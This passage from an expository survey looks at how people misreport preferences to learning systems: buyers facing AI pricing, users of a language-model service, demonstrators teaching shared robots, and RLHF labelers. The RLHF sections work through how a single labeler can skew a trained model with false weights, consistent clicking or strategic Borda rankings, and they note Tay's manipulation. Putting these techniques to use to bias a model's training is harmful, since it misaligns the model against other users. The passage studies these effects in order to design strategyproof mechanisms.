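She won't tell a lie that loses her more than this limit today. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 0.1 after a delay of 44 rounds and 0.01 after 66. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the delay must exceed 900 rounds before the limit falls to 0.01.

Delay doesn't make her completely honest. When she is almost indifferent between buying and refusing, she loses almost nothing by lying and may still gain from it. The AI therefore has to leave a margin of error, so a purchase at 0.50 might show only that her value is at least 0.45.

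The delay also slows the AI's learning. A simple way to build it in is to run $D$ copies of the learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy gets the answer from its last turn before its next one. But the copies don't share what they learn, so the total loss can be up to $D$ times as large. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this loss by testing less often. For a buyer with a fixed value, their algorithm tests a price in the middle of the range where her value could lie. While it waits out the delay, it charges a price it expects her to accept. It then cuts the range by a quarter, rather than by half, to allow for lies that lose her little, and tests again.

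With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 rounds in all, this algorithm needs 33 tests and about 2,800 rounds to find her value to within 0.0001. If she were sure to answer honestly, a binary search would need only 14 tests. The seller loses much less than the extra time suggests, because it keeps selling during the waits at prices that approach her value. The loss grows in proportion to $\log T + T_\gamma \log T_\gamma$, so the delay adds to the loss from learning rather than multiplying it.

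The right delay depends on how patient the buyer is. If the AI doesn't know her discount factor, it can run several searches with different delays and combine their results, at some further loss. The buyer must also believe that the delay is real. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that holds back the data, which would make the promise credible in much the same way as Doval and Skreta's mechanisms. But the delay protects only the learner, because when it ends, the AI uses the buyer's honest answer to charge her nearly all that the good is worth to her.

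### Acting more skeptical than one is

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) applies the same remedy to a company that sells access to a language model. The company charges by the amount of text the model processes and internally estimates whether the model will succeed at a request. It can recommend that the user proceed or admit that the model will probably fail. The company earns more whenever the user proceeds, but the user wants to pay only for successes.

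In this model, the user hides his belief about how likely the AI is to succeed, rather than a preference. Suppose a success is worth 1 to him, a failure is worth −1 and stopping is worth 0. If he expects a third of his requests to succeed, the company can recommend proceeding with all the requests that would succeed and half of those that would fail. He then sees an even chance that a recommended request will succeed, so he is just willing to proceed, and by his own estimate he gains nothing on average. If the company thought he expected only one success in five, it could recommend no more than a quarter of the requests that would fail. By his own estimate he would then gain $\frac13 - \frac23 \times \frac14 = \frac16$ per request. He therefore has a reason to turn down some recommendations he would rather follow, to seem more skeptical.

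The company's algorithm searches for his belief by changing how often it gives a test recommendation for bad requests. Each response shows whether his belief is above or below some cutoff. The algorithm records only his first response to each test, then keeps the policy fixed for $m$ more periods and ignores his responses in them. If it counted those later responses, the last of them would affect the policy almost at once, and he would have a strong reason to fake them. Under this rule, he can gain at most $\gamma^{m+1}/(1-\gamma)$ from a false response. After the search, the company makes its recommendations slightly more reliable than its estimate requires, because a small error in the estimate could otherwise lead him to ignore them.

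Li and Lin compare the company's earnings with what it could have earned if it had known his belief from the start. Over $T$ periods, the shortfall grows no faster than $\log^2 T/(1-\gamma)$. The search takes about $\log T$ tests, each followed by a wait that also grows with $\log T$. The guarantee holds even when the comparison is with a company that plans the entire relationship and can threaten to stop giving him information if he ever disobeys.

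The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The company must know the user's payoffs, how often requests really succeed and how much he discounts the future, and it must not discount its own earnings. His belief must also stay the same, though a real user would revise it as he saw requests succeed or fail. He must also be impatient, because Li and Lin proved that whatever algorithm the company uses, some user will cost it an amount proportional to $T_\gamma$. Their proof turns the problem back into a sale, with the user's odds of success as the buyer's value and the bad recommendations he follows as the price.

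### Assistants that remember their users

The ratchet effect matters for an assistant with long-term memory only where the assistant could use that memory against the user. A user has no reason to hide an allergy from an assistant that suggests recipes, but if the same assistant chooses which offers she sees, she has a reason to hide that she usually pays for the fastest delivery.

The simplest remedy is to keep her history out of those decisions. Amin and colleagues point out that a pricing rule is strategyproof if it sets each buyer's price using only what earlier buyers did, because a buyer's choices then can't change what she pays. An assistant could similarly learn from some users how to make offers to others, though those offers would be less personal.

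Delay is less practical. Suppose someone uses an assistant ten times a day and has an effective horizon of a month, or 300 interactions. To bring the largest possible gain from a lie below 0.01, the assistant would need a delay of about 3,100 interactions, or ten months, according to the formula in Haghtalab and colleagues. By then, many preferences in the memory would be out of date. But the formula assumes the worst case, in which one lie can change every later interaction from worthless to perfect. A shorter delay would be enough if each answer had only a small effect.

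Imitation is also harder to sustain with an assistant than with a ranger, because a user who pretends to have different tastes has to accept help that suits those tastes, often on tasks that matter to her. This gives her a reason to be honest even if the developer adopts no special policy. But the developer can't easily strengthen that reason as the ranger did, because the ranger had only two known types to plan for, while an assistant's users differ in many ways.

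A company with many users may also restrain itself. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) argues that when one principal deals with many agents, breaking a promise to one can lead others to punish her, which partly restores her ability to commit. This would work with an assistant only if users found out how it treats other people, and each user normally sees only their own offers.

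## Demonstrations from several people who want different things

A shopper misleads a pricing AI because it would use her true preferences against her. People can also have reason to mislead a robot meant to help everyone, because each person wants its compromise to be closer to what they prefer.

Fickinger and colleagues described this problem in July 2020 and returned to it in a second paper that December. In the simplest version of their multi-principal assistance game, $N$ people each have a private reward function, $R_i$, and each demonstrates one trajectory, $\tau_i$, a sequence of states and actions. The robot watches all the demonstrations, then produces its own trajectory, $\tau_R$, aiming to maximize the total reward, $R_1(\tau_R) + \dots + R_N(\tau_R)$. But each person chooses her demonstration to maximize only her own term in that sum.

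### Why the robot ends up averaging

Many programs that learn from demonstrations describe a trajectory by its features, such as the time spent in each room. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the list of feature totals for a trajectory and $\omega$ the weights that a person puts on them, so that her reward is $\omega \cdot \phi(\tau)$. A widely used method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people are more likely to show trajectories they value more:

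$$P(\tau \mid \omega) = \frac{e^{\omega \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{Z(\omega)},$$

where $Z(\omega)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The simplest way to learn from $N$ people is to pool their demonstrations, as though one person had given them all, and find the weights that make the whole set most probable. The logarithm of that probability is

$$\sum_i \omega \cdot \phi(\tau_i) - N \log Z(\omega).$$

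The slope of $\log Z(\omega)$ is the average feature total that the model predicts. At the best weights the slope of the whole expression is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega[\phi(\tau)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \phi(\tau_i).$$

The fitted model therefore reproduces the average of what people showed, which is why researchers call this feature matching. It has the same weakness as the averaging rule for Ana and Ben's assistant. If person $i$ wants the robot to have features $\phi_i^*$, she should demonstrate

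$$\phi(\tau_i) = N\phi_i^* - \sum_{j \neq i}\phi(\tau_j),$$

or $N$ times her target minus everything the others showed. If she can't produce that, she should come as close as she can.

Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbors, and their building is buying a cleaning robot that will divide its time the same way in every apartment. Ana honestly spends 0.2 of her demonstration in the kitchen. Ben wants the robot to spend 0.6 of its time there. If he showed 0.6, the robot would settle on the average, 0.4. To get 0.6, he has to show $2 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 1.0$, so he cleans only the kitchen, and the robot settles on 0.6.

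The formula is exact only if the robot keeps the randomness of the fitted model. A robot that maximized the inferred reward might spend all its time in whichever room scored higher, and a small lie could then switch it from one room to another.

If Ana exaggerates too, she skips the kitchen and the robot settles on 0.5, the same kind of equilibrium as with their assistant. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, solved this game for any number of people who report to an averaging rule, where each person's loss is the squared distance between the result and her target. If everyone's target is different, all but at most one of them exaggerate to the limit in equilibrium. Anyone who stops short of the limit gets exactly what she wants, but she usually has to misreport to get it. If Cara joins Ana and Ben and wants 0.4, she has to show 0.2, because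 Ana shows 0, Ben shows 1, and the robot averages all three.

People can reach this outcome without knowing one another's preferences. Li and colleagues point out that if people take turns revising their reports, each needs to see only what the others last reported. Taking turns like this is easier with numbers on a form than with demonstrations, which people often give only once and where the others can't see them.

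### How hard the lie is to compute

Ben's lie takes one line of arithmetic, but most tasks have many features and rules about how a person can move. In their July paper, Fickinger and colleagues tested a program that looks for misleading demonstrations on a 5-by-6 grid, with three features and 40 steps. The manipulator put weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 on the features. Whether she gained by lying depended on what the other person teaching the robot wanted. Her best demonstration was the honest one when the other person cared only about the first feature, which she also valued. When the other person cared only about the third feature, which didn't matter to her, the program found a different path that served her better.

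The December paper claims that a demonstrator can compute her best response in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The program chooses the probability of being in each square and taking each action at each step, rather than searching through paths one by one. The feature totals are weighted sums of these probabilities. The rules of movement are linear equations, because the probability of being in a square now must equal the probability of having just moved there. Finding the totals closest to the manipulator's target is then a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly.

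This matters because some voting researchers have hoped that a rule would be protected from manipulation if finding a lie that helps the liar were too hard computationally. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that pooled feature matching has no such protection, and their solver found its answers in "very short time".

The proof's solution is a set of probabilities, so a person following it may have to choose her path partly at random and match the target only on average. Finding a single path with exactly the right totals can be much harder, since it includes the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given sum, for which no fast general method is known. But a manipulator rarely needs an exact match. Ben gains from showing 0.9 even if he can't manage 1.0. Not knowing the other people's demonstrations is likely to hinder him more, since the calculation requires them or a good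 guess at them.

### When people live with what they demonstrate

Ben's lie is free only if his demonstration has no other effect on him. If he is cleaning his own apartment, he now has a spotless kitchen and a dirty bathroom. Fickinger and colleagues add this direct stake to each person's goal, with a weight $\beta$ for how much her own demonstration matters to her relative to the robot's behavior:

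$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}[R_i(\tau_R)].$$

Suppose Ben loses the square of the distance from 0.6, both in his own cleaning and in the robot's. If Ana shows 0.2 and Ben shows $x$, he minimizes

$$\beta(x - 0.6)^2 + \left(\frac{x + 0.2}{2} - 0.6\right)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = 0.6 + \frac{0.4}{1 + 4\beta}.$$

Ben shows 1.0 when he has no stake but 0.68 when $\beta = 1$, and the robot then settles on 0.44 instead of 0.6. The table gives the outcomes when one or both people are strategic. Its last column is the sum of Ana's and Ben's losses from the robot's behavior, excluding any loss from their own demonstrations.

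| Who is strategic, and with what stake | Ana shows | Ben shows | Robot does | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Ben, no stake | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.160 |
| Ben, $\beta = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.083 |
| Both, no stake | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Both, $\beta = 1$ for each | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Both, $\beta = 1$ for Ana only | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.109 |

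When both have the same stake, their exaggerations cancel out and the robot does what it would have done if both had been honest. When only Ana has a stake, the result is worse than when neither has one, and it favors Ben. A developer who mixes demonstrations from people at work and people in a test room therefore gives the people in the test room an advantage.

The same stake reduces misreporting more when there are more demonstrators, because each has less influence on the average. If nine people show 0.2 and Ben is the tenth, a stake of 1 lowers his demonstration to about 0.64.

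No stake makes Ben completely honest in this example. With $\beta = 1$, moving from 0.60 to 0.61 loses him 0.0001 on his own cleaning but gains him about 0.002 from the robot. A larger stake makes his best exaggeration smaller but doesn't remove it, because the first small step away from the truth loses him almost nothing.

A stake also discourages useful teaching. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office-supplies example, the human gives up 0.02 on her own items to teach the robot something that gains her 4.1. If her own items mattered to her more than about 205 times as much as the robot's items, she would make the ones she preferred, and the robot would misunderstand her.

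### How large the stake must be

People can be completely honest if they give up at least some minimum reward with every lie. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial when people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions. For their main result, they assume that each step gives a whole-number reward between 0 and $M$. They state that if $\beta > M$, every mechanism is straightforward, meaning that each person has a dominant strategy. This would avoid the theorems of the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which rule out nearly all straightforward mechanisms when people earn nothing directly from their demonstrations.

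The paper gives the bound without a proof, and the natural argument for it works only when the task has a single step. If rewards are whole numbers, a person who gives a demonstration worse than her best loses at least 1, which lowers her total by at least $\beta$. But if the task has $T$ steps, the lie might raise her reward from the robot by as much as $M$ at every step, or $MT$ in all, so $\beta > MT$ is a sufficient condition.

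A stake $\beta$ between $M$ and $MT$ may not prevent lying. Suppose three people each demonstrate a ten-step route, and the robot follows the route shown most often, choosing at random if there is a tie. Each step is worth 0 or 1, so $M = 1$. Route A is worth 10 to Cara, route B is worth 9 and route C is worth 0. The other two people show B and C. If Cara shows A, the robot picks one of the three routes at random, which is worth 6.33 to her on average. If she shows B, the robot follows B, and she gets 9. With $\beta = 2$, the lie loses her 2 and gains her 2.67, so she lies even though $\beta$ is twice $M$. If the others had shown A and C, she would do better to show A, so her best demonstration depends on what the others show.

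For rewards that are not whole numbers, the paper replaces $M$ with $M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the gap between a person's highest reward for a single step and her next highest. This needs a similar correction, because two whole routes can differ in value by much less than $\gamma$. The developer has to know the gap between a person's best demonstration and her next best. If two demonstrations are equally good for her, she can choose between them strategically without losing anything, whatever her stake.

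In the December paper's grid experiment, the strategic demonstrator became honest once $\beta$ exceeded 100, and the total reward from the robot's behavior rose markedly. The threshold of 100 doesn't test either bound, because the solver weighed her stake against a squared distance in features rather than the reward she would get from the robot.

Smaller stakes still reduce the number of people who can gain by lying. Fickinger and colleagues calculate this for a vote among three people over three options, where the option with the most votes wins and ties are broken at random. Each voter's utilities for the options sum to 1. Lying can help a voter only when the other two split between her second and third choices. If she then votes honestly, all three options tie and her expected utility is 1/3. If she votes for her second choice, it wins. With no stake, she gains by lying whenever her second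 choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of one-third of all possible sets of utilities.

With $\beta = 1$, she also gets the value of the option she votes for, as she would if voting meant using it once herself. Someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would gain 0.067 from the lie but lose 0.1 on her own vote, so she is honest. Someone with 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 would gain 0.087 and lose 0.03, so she still lies. The manipulable share falls from 1/3 to 1/9. By the same geometry, the share for a stake of $\beta$ is $1/(3(1+2\beta))$, so a stake of 10 leaves about 1.6%. The July paper gives 1/9 as the share of utilities for which a stake removes the incentive to lie, but that share should be $1/3 - 1/9 = 2/9$.

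### Learning while people operate the robot

Developers can increase the stake by asking for more demonstrations. The July paper models this with a bandit apprentice game. (A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options, called arms.) Several people take turns operating a robot by remote control. Each person knows how much reward every option gives her, and she receives that reward whenever she picks it. The robot sees only her choices. After everyone has had $T$ turns, the robot acts once on everyone's behalf.

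Each lie now loses a person at least the gap between her best and second-best options, and all her lies together can gain her at most the value of her best option in the final round. Suppose her best option is worth 0.6 and the next is worth 0.4. If she lies more than three times, she loses more than 0.6, so she ends up worse off than if she had been honest throughout. Once $T$ exceeds 30, this is always the result if she picks her favorite less than 90% of the time, because she is then lying more than three times. Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this argument.

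If the robot records only the option each person picks most often and then takes a majority vote, far fewer turns are enough to make honesty a dominant strategy. To change her recorded vote, a person has to pick something else at least half the time. In this example, honesty is dominant once each person has more than six turns.

But the calculation assumes that the robot acts only once after learning. If it repeated the chosen action 1,000 times, a person could gain up to 1,000 times as much from a successful lie, and each person would need more than 6,000 turns for the same guarantee. The stake is in effect the ratio of the time people spend demonstrating to the time the robot then spends acting, which is very small for a robot that learns from an afternoon of demonstrations and then works for years.

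Honest demonstrations may also leave out information the robot needs. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. Each person demonstrates her favorite, which is worth 0.6 to the two of them combined. The second option is worth 0.8 combined, but neither person demonstrates it.

Fickinger and colleagues propose a mechanism that draws out people's full rankings. Each person chooses an action several times, and the robot carries out a choice only if she hasn't made it before. Since she prefers rewards sooner, she works down from her favorite. An action gets one point if she chooses it first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on. Half of the time, the robot picks an action uniformly at random. Otherwise, it picks each action with probability proportional to its points, so she does best to rank the actions truthfully whatever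 the others do. With $K$ actions, the best possible total reward exceeds the mechanism's average by a factor that grows no faster than $\sqrt{K \log K}$. This is a worst-case guarantee, and it is weak for important decisions, since few people would accept a robot that picks at random half of the time.

### What Tay does and does not illustrate

The main real-world example in these papers is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Fickinger and colleagues attribute the pranksters' success to how many messages they sent and how extreme those messages were. They suggest the trouble would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where profanity has consequences for the writer.

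Tay may not have averaged its inputs as the cleaning robot does. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but, according to PCWorld, did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had asked the bot to "repeat after me" and that it later reused what it had repeated. If so, the pranksters exploited a product feature rather than giving exaggerated demonstrations of how they wanted the bot to talk.

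The proposed remedy also differs from the one in the theory. In the model, the consequences of a demonstration depend on the demonstrator's own preferences, so she is worse off only if she misrepresents them. A work account makes offensive messages risky for everyone, so even people who sincerely want an offensive chatbot would hide that preference. Microsoft might have been happy with that, but it would have been filtering content rather than encouraging honesty.

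### How economists attach consequences to answers

Economists have long tried to measure what something is worth to a person by attaching consequences to her answer. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, she states the most she would pay for an item, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her stated maximum, she buys at that price. Otherwise, she doesn't buy. Her answer affects whether she buys but not the price she pays. Suppose a mug is worth \$6 to her. If she says \$8 and the price is \$7, she overpays by \$1. If she says \$4 and the price is \$5, she misses a gain of \$1. Stating her true value is therefore a dominant strategy.

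But if the price is equally likely to be anything from \$0 to \$10, overstating by \$2 costs her only 20 cents on average, and overstating by \$1 costs her 5 cents. As with Ben's cleaning, the penalty for a small lie is almost zero. The procedure works when a false answer has no other benefit, but if the same answers also trained a shared AI, even a little influence over it could be worth more than 5 cents to her.

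In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) attached consequences to ratings, which are closer to the feedback that AI developers collect. They wanted to learn what employers look for without sending them fake applications. Employers who recruited at the University of Pennsylvania each rated 40 résumés they knew were hypothetical. In return, each received the résumés of 10 real students, chosen to match the preferences in those ratings. The task typically took half an hour and offered no other reward, so participants presumably valued the matches and had reason to rate carefully.

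Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that employers may not have judged hypothetical résumés as rigorously as real ones. The incentive also applies only to preferences used in the matching. The researchers left preferences about race and gender out of the matching, so ratings that reflected them could not improve an employer's matches.

This method works because each employer's matches are based only on her own ratings, so the system serves her alone, as in an ordinary assistance game. If the same ratings also trained a search tool for every employer, she might give low ratings to the kind of candidate she most wanted, to keep rivals from finding them. A developer could similarly give each demonstrator a personal model trained on her own demonstrations, alongside the shared one. This would discourage her from lying, but only to the extent that she cared about the personal model.

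### Work that leaves the demonstrator with no stake

People already have a direct stake when they demonstrate something they are doing for themselves, such as heating their homes or driving to work. People hired by a developer to produce data don't. An operator who guides a robot arm through making dinner in a laboratory doesn't eat the dinner, and a contractor who writes model answers to other people's medical questions doesn't follow the advice. Their pay may depend on speed or on passing a quality check, but they don't have to live with the results of a false preference the way Ben has to live with a dirty bathroom.

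Labelers who compare a language model's outputs have no direct stake either, because they earn the same fee whichever answer they mark.

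## How preference labels can be distorted in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Because a labeler has no direct stake, she loses nothing by marking the answer she likes less. Any gain depends on how her labels affect the finished model. In the setting that Kleine Buening and colleagues analyze, each labeler receives a fixed set of prompts, each with two possible answers, and marks one answer per prompt as preferred. The developer estimates her reward function from her labels, combines the estimates for all labelers, and trains the language model to do well on the combination.

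As in the model of demonstrations, a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of features, here the features of an answer. The developer knows the features and has to estimate only the weights. A labeler can't add prompts or write answers, so she can mislead the developer only by labeling as though she had different weights.

### How a false report changes the chosen answer

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two labelers and two answers, $a$ and $b$. Each answer has two features, which we can call detail and friendliness. Labeler 1 cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about friendliness, so the weights are (0, 1). Answer $a$ has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer $b$ has (3/4, 0). The training method picks the answer with the higher total reward.

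| | Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, true weights (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, reported weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total after the false report** | 0.50 | **0.75** |

Labeler 1 gets $b$ by reporting (1, −1), as if she disliked friendliness, and raises her utility from 1/2 to 3/4. Labeler 2's utility falls from 1/2 to zero, and the sum of their true utilities falls from 1 to 3/4.

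Her labels would hardly look suspicious. She prefers $b$, and under the Bradley–Terry formula she would honestly pick it over $a$ 56% of the time. The false weights raise this to 68%. She has no real preference between answers that differ only in friendliness, but she now picks the less friendly one more than half the time.

The lie works because the two reports add up to (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0), which are labeler 1's true weights. She has cancelled labeler 2's influence, just as Ben cancelled Ana's when he demonstrated for the cleaning robot. Labeler 2 can do the same by reporting (−1, 2), and labeler 1 can respond with (2, −2). They can keep escalating until they reach whatever limit the developer sets on the weights.

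This example is half of the paper's proof that two published methods for learning from people who disagree are not strategyproof (Proposition 3.3). The method in the example, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximizes total reward and uses cautious estimates where it has few labels. The cautious estimates make no difference here, because the proof assumes enough labels to estimate the weights exactly.

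The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the reward of whichever labeler is worst off. Suppose labeler 2's weights are now (1/2, 1/2). If both labelers report honestly, $a$ gives each of them 1/2, while $b$ gives labeler 2 only 3/8, so the method picks $a$. If labeler 1 instead reports (1, −1), her reported reward from $a$ is 0, and the method switches to $b$. The proof considers only models that always give the same answer. If the model could randomize, the same misreport would lead it to give $b$ 57% of the time, which would still raise labeler 1's average reward from 0.50 to 0.64.

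### A feature that nobody cares about

Proposition 3.4 concerns how much damage one labeler can do. Suppose eleven people label answers that vary in usefulness, in how much they promote a political cause, and in how many bullet points they contain. Labeler 1 cares only about the cause and gives it a weight of 1, the largest the developer allows. The other ten care only about usefulness, and each gives it a weight of 0.1. Nobody cares about bullet points.

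Answer $a$ scores 0.990 on usefulness and zero on the rest. Answer $b$ scores 0.1 on the cause, 0.995 on bullet points and zero on usefulness. With honest labels, $a$ wins by 0.990 to 0.1. Labeler 1 can't change the result by exaggerating her interest in the cause, because $b$ scores so low on it that she would need a weight of nearly 10. But if she labels as though she cared only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, $b$ wins by 0.995 to 0.990. She gains 0.1, and the others' score falls to zero.

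The ten other labelers have no reason to mark bullet points down, so their labels don't offset hers. They pick $a$ over $b$ about 52% of the time, while she picks $b$ 73% of the time. The method ranks $b$ higher because it treats her greater consistency as a much stronger preference. Someone checking the data for political bias would find only a preference for bullet points.

According to the published abstract, a single strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". This holds for the share of welfare lost, which can approach 100%, but the example depends on the other labelers having weak preferences. If each of the ten gave usefulness a weight of 1, $a$ would score 9.9, and no report the developer allows could overturn that result.

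The paper also defines social welfare as the average of the labelers' utilities, but its proof uses their sum. The average loss in this example is only 0.08 per person. One person's lie can lower average welfare by at most $4BL/k$, where $k$ is the number of labelers, $B$ is the greatest length of a labeler's weight vector, and $L$ is the greatest length of an answer's feature vector. This limit shrinks as the number of labelers grows.

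### Exaggerating with yes-or-no labels

Many developers pool the labels from all labelers and fit a single reward function. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a labeler can still gain by overstating how strongly she feels.

Fitting a reward model to pooled labels resembles the feature matching that averages people's demonstrations, because the fitted model's choices match the pooled labels on average, feature by feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the finished model is given the same mix of choices as the labelers were and chooses between two answers with the probabilities it has learned. Under these assumptions, they prove that the model serves each person exactly as well, on average, as a system that answers every request by copying the choice of a randomly drawn labeler.

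A labeler who supplies a share $\lambda$ of the labels therefore controls that share of the outcome. Let $g_z$ be her true reward gap between the two answers in pair $z$, and suppose she labels as though every gap were $\nu$ times as large. Measured against a model that picks at random, her utility is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[g_z\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\nu g_z}} - \frac12\right)\right] + \text{a part that she can't affect}.$$

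Raising $\nu$ makes the labeler pick her favorite more often in every pair where she has one, so her utility always rises. The table shows the effect for a labeler who supplies 10% of the labels and has a true gap of 1.

| Gap she reports | How often she marks her favorite | Rise in how often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 73% | – |
| 2 | 88% | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 95% | 2.2 points |
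| 5 | 99% | 2.6 points |
| No finite gap | 100% | 2.7 points |

By the theorem, no best report exists, because a larger gap is always better than a smaller one. A person who can only click on one of two answers can more simply click on her favorite every time, since training interprets consistency as strength of preference. Even if she sees each pair only once, she can follow a rule such as always picking the shorter answer, and the fitted model will give brevity a very large weight.

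Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition counts this as misreporting, even though every label correctly shows which answer the labeler prefers and most developers would call her careful. They define a false report by the probabilities of its labels, partly because letting labelers change individual labels afterwards would blur the difference between manipulation and correcting one's own mistakes.

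Exaggeration is harmful because the labels no longer show how much each person cares. Suppose two labelers prefer answer B to answer A by 0.2 each, and a third prefers A by 2, so A is better by 1.6 in total. If each labeler provides an equal share of the labels and answers honestly, the model gives A 59% of the time. If all three always mark their favorite, it gives A only 33% of the time. The labelers can't exaggerate any further at that point, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of training is then strategyproof.

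One person's gain is usually tiny. In the dataset of 2,387 labelers that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, a labeler with an equal share of the labels and a true gap of 1 could shift the model's choices by at most about 0.01 percentage points. But being consistent takes her almost no effort, and a group of labelers with the same aim could shift the model much further.

### Pooled comparisons as a vote

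Labelers can also gain by marking the worse answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled comparisons rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. For a set of answers $\mathcal{A}$, they define the count of an answer $a$ as its average chance of winning a comparison:

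$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b).$$

The best-fitting scores must predict how often each answer wins overall. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against the same rivals, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score. An and Du note that developers adopt this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

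Suppose five labelers compare every pair of four answers and always mark the one they rank higher. Three rank the answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. Each answer appears in 15 comparisons, and the table shows how many it wins.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | **13** | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| One supporter of B puts A last | 11 | **12** | 6 | 1 |
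| All five put their favorite's main rival last | 9 | 6 | **10** | 5 |

A single supporter of B makes B win with two false labels, marking C and D as better than A. Her label for A versus B, the comparison that matters to her, is truthful. If all five labelers use the same tactic, C wins, although every one of them thinks C is worse than both A and B.

A Borda count, like consistent clicking, ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and give low ratings to information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave this information out, which helps the majority slightly and harms poorer students a great deal. A low-income student who falsely ranked the most popular topics last would make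 the chatbot more likely to mention the grant, so misreporting can also raise total welfare.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels on pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In practice, developers often have labelers compare answers from their current model. Poor answers like C and D then come up less often, so a labeler has fewer chances to rank a strong rival below them.

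Whether a lie works also depends on how the developer uses the scores. The lie about A works because the trained model gives the answer with the highest score. It would not work with the kind of model Wojtowicz and colleagues study, which chooses between two given answers, because each pair of answers counts separately. Ordinary RLHF falls between these cases, since it pushes the model toward high scores but penalizes it for drifting too far from the original model.

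### What a labeler has to know

Most of these lies require some knowledge of the other labelers. Suppose that in the first example labeler 2 doesn't care about friendliness, so her true weights are (0.2, 0), and that the model can also give a third, hostile answer, $c$, with features (1/2, −1/2). If labeler 1 is honest, the method picks $b$, which is worth 0.75 to labeler 1. If she reports (1, −1), the combined weights are (1.2, −1), and $c$ beats $b$ by 1.1 to 0.9. The hostile answer is worth only 0.5 to her, so the lie leaves her worse off.

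It is safer for labeler 1 to exaggerate her true weights. In the original example, she could have reported (3, 0), which also makes $b$ win, by 2.25 to 2. Scaling up her true weights can't make her worse off under a rule that maximizes the total, whatever labeler 2 reports. She only has to know that the developer adds up everyone's rewards and doesn't rescale them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that labelers care about the finished model, which may not be true of contractors who never think about the job again. Rawat's list of influences on labelers includes inattention, ideology and the contracting process that selects them. Even honest labelers can therefore give a distorted picture, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the labelers represent the wider population.

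Some developers may ask each group for a complete reward model instead of labels. A group can then exaggerate its preferences by reporting larger numbers.

### Strategic labels and corrupted data

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) bound the damage that bad labels can do. Their system learns from one comparison in each of $K$ rounds, while an adversary flips at most $C$ labels. Their upper bound on the total loss has two main parts. One grows with $\sqrt{K}$ and would be present even if all the labels were clean. The other comes from the corruption and grows in proportion to $C$.

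*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) lets an attacker change a fraction $\epsilon$ of a fixed dataset in any way. It trains several interacting agents and measures how much one of them could gain by abandoning its trained behavior. One of its upper bounds on this gain grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so four times as much corrupted data doubles the bound.

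These guarantees hold whatever the attacker wants, which makes them useful against sabotage. They help less when many labelers are strategic. If one label in ten is false, $C$ grows as fast as $K$, and Ni and Lai's limit on the loss per round no longer shrinks toward zero. If everyone exaggerates, nearly the whole dataset may be corrupted. Even a small fraction of false labels can decide a close contest. In the vote among four answers, two false labels out of 30 changed the winner.

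A developer who expects corrupted labels gives less weight to doubtful ones, while one who expects strategic labeling looks for a rule that removes the incentive to lie, such as taking the median of the labelers' estimated weights instead of their sum. Labelers' motives are hard to infer from their labels, and a filter that removed unusual labels could also remove honest ones from the low-income students who wanted to hear about the Pell Grant.

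## What people do when they know they are training an AI

Researchers can rarely infer a labeler's motive from her answers, but they can change the motive and see whether the answers change. They usually tell some people that their choices will train an AI, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups.

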